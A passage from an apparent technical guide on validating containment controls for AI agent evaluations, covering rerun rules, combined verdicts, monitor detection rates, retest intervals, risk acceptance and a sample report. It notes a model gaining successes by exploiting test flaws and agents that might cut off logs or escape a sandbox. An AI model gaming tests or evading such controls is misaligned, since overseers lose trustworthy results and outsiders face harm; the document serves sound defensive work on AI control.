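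Agent evaluations have a similar problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for auditing recorded test results that repeats a task to check whether the result is stable. In one case the benchmark had recorded a pass, but the task succeeded in only three of five repeats, so the audit did not accept the pass. Of 84 recorded passes from five models, 20 failed this check. Some variation is normal in a language model, but a gateway that gives different answers to the same request has a fault, and a later pass shows only that the fault is intermittent.

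Rerunning a test after an inconclusive result can bias the outcome, even if the team never discards a fail. Suppose the gateway leaks in 30% of tests, and half of these leaks come from an overload that also destroys the records. The team sees a pass in 70% of tests, a fail in 15% and an inconclusive result in 15%. If it reruns every inconclusive test until it gets a definite answer, it ends with a fail only about 18% of the time (15/85), although the gateway leaks in 30% of tests. Frequent inconclusive results may therefore be a sign of a fault in the control as well as in the test.

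### Rerun rules in ProtoArena and EvoX

In *ProtoArena*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had five models attack network protocols in 80 test environments, with three levels of guidance. They sorted runs by how they ended and reran any affected by a tool error, an environment failure or incomplete evidence before entering a result in the final table. They did not rerun an attempt just because the agent exceeded its budget, since the agent was responsible for that.

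This division is sensible, but allowing a rerun for "incomplete evidence" is risky when the tested system can cause it. An agent that crashes the service it is attacking may also cut off the logs. The paper also sets no limit on reruns. A team testing a gateway should set one and report how many reruns it used.

In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare six harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), including one of their own. Their rules for selecting and invalidating attempts have version numbers, so readers can tell which rules produced a result. They score, exclude or quarantine each record. Failures that are clearly the agent's stay in the scores. The researchers can exclude an attempt if they verify a fault in the evaluation, or quarantine it for further review if the evidence conflicts. Replaced attempts remain traceable.

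Such rules can determine which harness ranks first when scores are close. The comparison covers 691 of the 792 planned task-model pairs because the other 101 lacked a valid score for at least one harness. EvoX succeeded in 56.2% of the 691 and its closest competitor in 55.9%, a difference of about two pairs. Classifying a few attempts differently could have reversed the order, and the people who classified them had built one of the harnesses being compared.

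For the running example, a rerun rule might read as follows:

- The team may rerun a test only if the records show one of the listed faults in the test equipment, and only after repairing it.
- A rerun repeats the whole test, including the probes that worked the first time.
- The team may rerun a test twice. If the result is still inconclusive, someone outside the team reviews the test.
- A fail stands until engineers change the control. The changed control is a new version and has no verdict until the team tests it.
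- The final report lists every attempt, with its time, result and cause.

The second item prevents the team from recording a pass by combining the successful parts of several attempts when the control never worked throughout any one of them.

### Combining verdicts

An evaluation usually depends on several controls, so their verdicts have to be combined into one to decide whether it may start. If all the controls have to work, a single fail makes the combined verdict a fail. If none fails, a single inconclusive result makes it inconclusive. If any one control would be enough, a single pass makes the combined verdict a pass.

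| First control | Second control | Both must work | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Pass |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Inconclusive | Fail | Fail | Inconclusive |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Combined verdicts follow the rules for "and" and "or" in Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, where an unknown value could turn out either true or false. A combination that includes an unknown has a definite value only if that value would be the same either way. For instance, if the gateway and the monitor must both pass and the gateway has failed, the monitor's missing result cannot change the combined verdict, so nobody needs to wait for it before stopping the evaluation.

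The table uses only the verdicts, so it can miss what the underlying records show together. Suppose a supervisor lifted the block on either the gateway or the outer firewall during a probe, but the log doesn't show which. Each control is inconclusive, and so is the result in the "one is enough" column. Yet the records establish that one of the two blocks was in place throughout. An assessor can recognise this by considering every run that fits the records, as in the previous section. The table errs on the safe side here, so it is a reasonable default for software.

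Requiring every control to pass can delay evaluations when the tests are unreliable. If each of ten tests gives a definite answer 95% of the time, and inconclusive results occur independently, all ten give definite answers only about 60% of the time. Four evaluations in ten would then start late because of an inconclusive test. The remedy is to make the tests more reliable, since moving controls to the "one is enough" column would weaken the protection.

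### Redundant controls

The declaration must state in advance which column applies. Otherwise, a team whose gateway has just failed might point to the outer firewall and claim that one block was always enough. If the design calls for two layers so that a single unknown flaw cannot let the agent out, the failure of either layer is a fail, even if no packet reached the internet. The monitor cannot replace the gateway because it only raises alerts and does not block traffic.

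Even where one control is enough, the team still has to consider faults that could disable both. Srivastava advises against assuming that controls fail independently. Without that assumption, two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time could fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. He requires a test with both controls degraded at the same time to justify a figure below 10%. In the running example, a supervisor could overload the gateway and the firewall together and then send the forbidden request.

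Several controls together don't necessarily protect better than one good control. GitHub Next tested its gate on 590 inputs, 295 of them harmful. The best group of three cheap detectors, each from a different model family, missed four of the harmful inputs, while a single expensive model missed three. Using different families is meant to reduce shared blind spots, but GitHub Next leaves measuring how often the families fail together to future work.

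### Missing results in a detection rate

The network monitor in the running example fails if it misses a single planted event. Other declarations set a minimum catch rate instead. Suppose the team adds a second monitor, which checks the agent's transcript for attacks on machines outside the task, and declares that it must catch at least 95% of planted events. The testers plant 100 events. The monitor catches 90 and misses two. The alert log is down for the other eight, so the testers can't tell whether the monitor caught them.

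If the team drops the eight undecided cases, the rate is 90 out of 92, or 97.8%, and the monitor appears to pass. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) also drops unknown verdicts, but it reports the share of cases that were decided alongside the rate. Here that share would be 92%. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do structural engineering, counts an unavailable required result as unsuccessful. Under that rule the rate would be 90%, and the monitor would appear to fail.

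Gao's formula puts the rate between 90%, if the monitor missed all eight, and 98%, if it caught them all. The required 95% lies inside this range, so the result is inconclusive. The monitor meets the requirement if it caught at least five of the eight, so establishing whether it did would settle the result. The monitor would have passed a 90% requirement and failed a 99% one regardless of what happened to the eight.

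de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, use the same bounds to rate how well online shops serve AI agents. They credit *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* with applying them to agent tests, and trace the idea back to work on missing data by the economist Charles Manski. They also refuse to rank a shop when too little of the evidence is available. Only 115 of 330 shops had enough evidence to be ranked, and those had median scores of 89 to 90, so what separated the shops was mostly the amount of evidence. A monitor's declaration can include a similar minimum, for example that at least 95 of 100 planted events must have a definite result.

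Dropping the eight inconclusive results would be fair only if the log's breakdown was unrelated to the monitor's performance. The bounds are useful because they hold whether or not the two were related.

The range from 90% to 98% describes only these 100 planted events. The monitor's detection rate on future events is less certain, so the team still needs the confidence calculation. If the team counts the eight inconclusive events as missed, 90 detections out of 100 support a rate of at least about 84% with 95% confidence. Dropping those eight would make the test appear to support 93%.

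### When a pass expires

A pass shows that the control worked on the day of the test. Once the environment changes or the expiry date in the declaration passes, that result no longer shows whether the control works. The verdict is then inconclusive, and the launch software should hold the run, as it would after a lost log.

Gao's AgentEval keeps an old verdict on file but excludes it from current reports if the evidence or the measuring software no longer matches. Changes that don't affect the measurement, such as a new page layout, need not invalidate the verdict. Zhang and colleagues attach the evidence that a task works to a fingerprint of the task's contents, so approval doesn't carry over to an edited version.

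| Change | Why the pass may no longer hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new virtual machine image | Its software may open new connections or start before the gateway's rules apply. | The gateway probes, including those during start-up |
| New network rules or gateway software | One added line can open a route. | All gateway probes and the watched failure |
| A newly registered domain name | A fictional target's name may now belong to someone. | Every invented name, before each run |
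| A more capable model | The declared adversary may be too weak. | The escape attempt, and the monitor with harder planted events |
| New alert rules or a new staff rota | Alerts may not arise, or may reach the wrong person. | Planted events, followed through to the operator |
| A newly published flaw in a component | The pass excluded unknown flaws, and this one is now known. | The affected route, after the repair |

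A fingerprint of the team's own files isn't enough to catch problems with domain names. Irregular warns that someone may register a name that a scenario uses. This changes nothing in the environment, so only a new search will find it. A match does no harm if the sandbox is sealed, but the search takes almost no effort and protects against a failure of the seal.

Switching to a more capable model also leaves the environment unchanged. The gateway will refuse a forbidden request from the stronger model just as it refused the testers' probe, so that evidence still holds. But the assumption that the agent could not find other routes is now weaker. Reviewing the adversary field for each new model, and dating each review, would help a team avoid AISI's mistake of reassessing too late.

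A team should also retest when it changes its measuring equipment. When METR switched the software it uses to test how long a task AI agents can complete, it re-evaluated models under the new setup, a step that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions with approval. A team that replaces its traffic recorder should at least repeat the permitted request and the watched failure.

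Srivastava proposes basing the response on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the changed part. If the part is critical, a major change invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the part is peripheral, even a major change requires no more than that confirmation. This avoids repeating every test after every update, but he describes the scheme as a set of untested defaults. It also suits network rules badly, because a one-character change to an allowlist would count as a patch and could open access to the whole internet. The gateway probes take little time, so the team should rerun them after any change to the gateway. Srivastava leaves open how to treat many small changes that add up, and suggests that each organisation set its own limit.

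### How often to retest

Some faults arise without anyone noticing a change, for example when a disk fills up or a certificate expires. Fire alarms and emergency valves can also break without anyone noticing until they are needed, so engineers run proof tests on them at fixed intervals.

A short calculation shows what the interval costs. Let λ be the rate at which the control silently fails and *T* the time between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the control has already failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next, so its average over the interval is

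(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

The control is therefore down, without anyone knowing, for about half the failure rate times the interval. With one silent failure a year:

| Time between tests | Share of time down, λ*T*/2 | Without the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| One week | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One month | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Three months | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| One year | 50% | 37% |

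With weekly tests, the control is down for about three and a half days a year, and with quarterly tests, for about six weeks. The approximation becomes poor once the interval between tests is long enough that a failure is likely within it.

The calculation assumes that the test always finds the fault and that the repair is immediate. The first assumption matters more. Suppose a weekly test detects 90% of the kinds of failure and a yearly inspection finds the rest. The first group contributes about 0.9% downtime and the second about 5%, for a total close to 6%. Testing daily would barely reduce this total, but adding a probe for an uncovered route could reduce it more.

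The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because many failures in evaluation environments come from changes. Testing straight after each change will find these failures sooner than testing on a fixed schedule. Scheduled tests are meant to catch failures that the list of retest triggers missed.

A longer interval between tests also leaves more to review when a retest fails. The team usually can't tell when the fault began, so it has to review every run since the last pass, which could mean three months of transcripts if tests are quarterly. A second test at the end of each evaluation limits the review to that evaluation and shows whether the control was still working when the last run finished.

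### Retesting against a deadline

A test that takes half a day is a serious burden on a deadline like Irregular's 48 to 72 hours, so the team can split it into two parts. Before every run, a short check sends one permitted and one forbidden request with the block in place. If each check takes ten seconds and the evaluation has 2,000 runs, done 100 at a time, the checks add less than four minutes in total. The team does the full test, in which a supervisor lifts the block and the testers plant events, before the evaluation and after any change.

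The slowest part of the full test in the running example is the planted event that sends one small request every ten minutes for three hours, about 6% of a 48-hour deadline. The testers can run it while colleagues prepare the tasks, as long as nobody changes the environment afterwards.

Repairs are harder to schedule than tests. If the recorder breaks with ten hours left, the team may have to choose between delivering the result late and relying on an unchecked gateway. A second environment that has already passed the same tests gives the team another option. The contract can also help by starting the evaluation period only when the critical controls have passed. The developer that commissions the tests usually sets the release date, so unlike an outside evaluator, it can also move that date.

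Skipping the evaluation is also risky, because a developer might release a dangerous model without anyone having measured what it could do. That risk is a good reason to postpone the release or to run the part of the evaluation whose controls have passed. It does little to justify running the rest while the network may be open, since the harm would fall on outsiders who had no say in the schedule.

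### Accepting a risk

A manager may reasonably decide to proceed without a pass. The manager then signs a risk acceptance, which records the control and its verdict, the reason for proceeding, the runs covered, any extra precautions and the acceptance's end date. Signing it allows those runs to proceed but doesn't change the verdict, because changing an inconclusive result to a pass would mislead everyone who later relied on it.

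Under Srivastava's rules, an exception needs a rationale, an approver and an expiry, and it doesn't change the status of any evidence. No one may record an accepted risk as a reduction in harm. Where serious harm is possible, the approver must not be the owner of the evaluation or of the business it serves.

His rule for restricted operation is stricter than the usual practice of proceeding on a small scale. If an unresolved claim concerns serious harm, the record has to list another, already tested control outside the model that prevents this harm from reaching people. Running only 5% of the planned simulations is not enough by itself, because the harm could occur in any of them.

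A manager can accept risks to the company itself, such as unreliable results or the loss of its own data, but cannot accept on behalf of outsiders the risk that an agent will break into their systems. A team should therefore not allow risk acceptance for a gateway that has failed validation or whose result is inconclusive. Acceptance may be reasonable for a control if another tested safeguard would still be in place should it fail.

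Acceptances tend to become routine, especially when renewing one takes less effort than repairing the log. The team can count them in each report and refuse to renew one without new evidence. By the third time the same monitor runs under an acceptance, the team effectively has no validated monitor.

### A sample report

OpenAI recommends that reports on evaluations by outside testers include the claim, the exact system tested, the number of attempts and retries, the checks for problems that could distort the result, and how confirmed problems changed the score. In its example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Without the successes the model got by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours. A report on controls needs similar information. The example report below uses invented results and covers an exercise that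 measures only whether the agent captures the flag.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Capture-the-flag exercise, 2,000 runs, no internet access |
| System tested | Machine image 41, gateway rules version 18, network alert rules version 9, transcript monitor version 3 (fingerprints attached) |
| Gateway (critical) | **Pass** on the second attempt. The first was inconclusive because a full disk had destroyed three records in the gateway's log. Engineers cleared the disk, and the testers repeated the whole test. |
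| Network monitor | **Pass** on the first attempt. Alerts arrived within 60 seconds for all 20 planted events, and none arrived for the benign look-alikes. |
| Stop mechanism (critical) | **Pass** on the first attempt. The empty job ended 12 seconds after the operator's command. |
| Transcript monitor | **Inconclusive** after one attempt. It caught 90 of 100 planted events and missed two, and the alert log was down for eight. The rate is between 90% and 98%, and the declaration requires 95%. |
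| Combined verdict | **Inconclusive**, because all four controls must work |
| Not tested | Unknown flaws in the gateway, and misuse of the permitted API connection |
| Risk acceptance | The head of security accepts the transcript monitor's result for this evaluation only. The tested gateway prevents traffic from reaching outside systems, and any network alert will end the run automatically. The new log server arrives on 10 December. |
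| Decision | Start |
| Valid | From 8 December 2026, 09:00, to 11 December, 09:00, or until any listed version changes |

The decision differs from the combined verdict for the reason recorded in the risk acceptance. A reader can also see that the gateway needed two attempts and judge whether the rerun was justified. The automatic stop is a new precaution, so the team has to test it with a planted event before the first run.

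When the new log server arrives, the testers plant another 100 events. If the transcript monitor catches fewer than 95, its verdict becomes a fail and the acceptance no longer applies, because the head of security accepted an uncertain result rather than a known failure. The team then stops any remaining runs and searches the finished transcripts for attacks the monitor may have missed.
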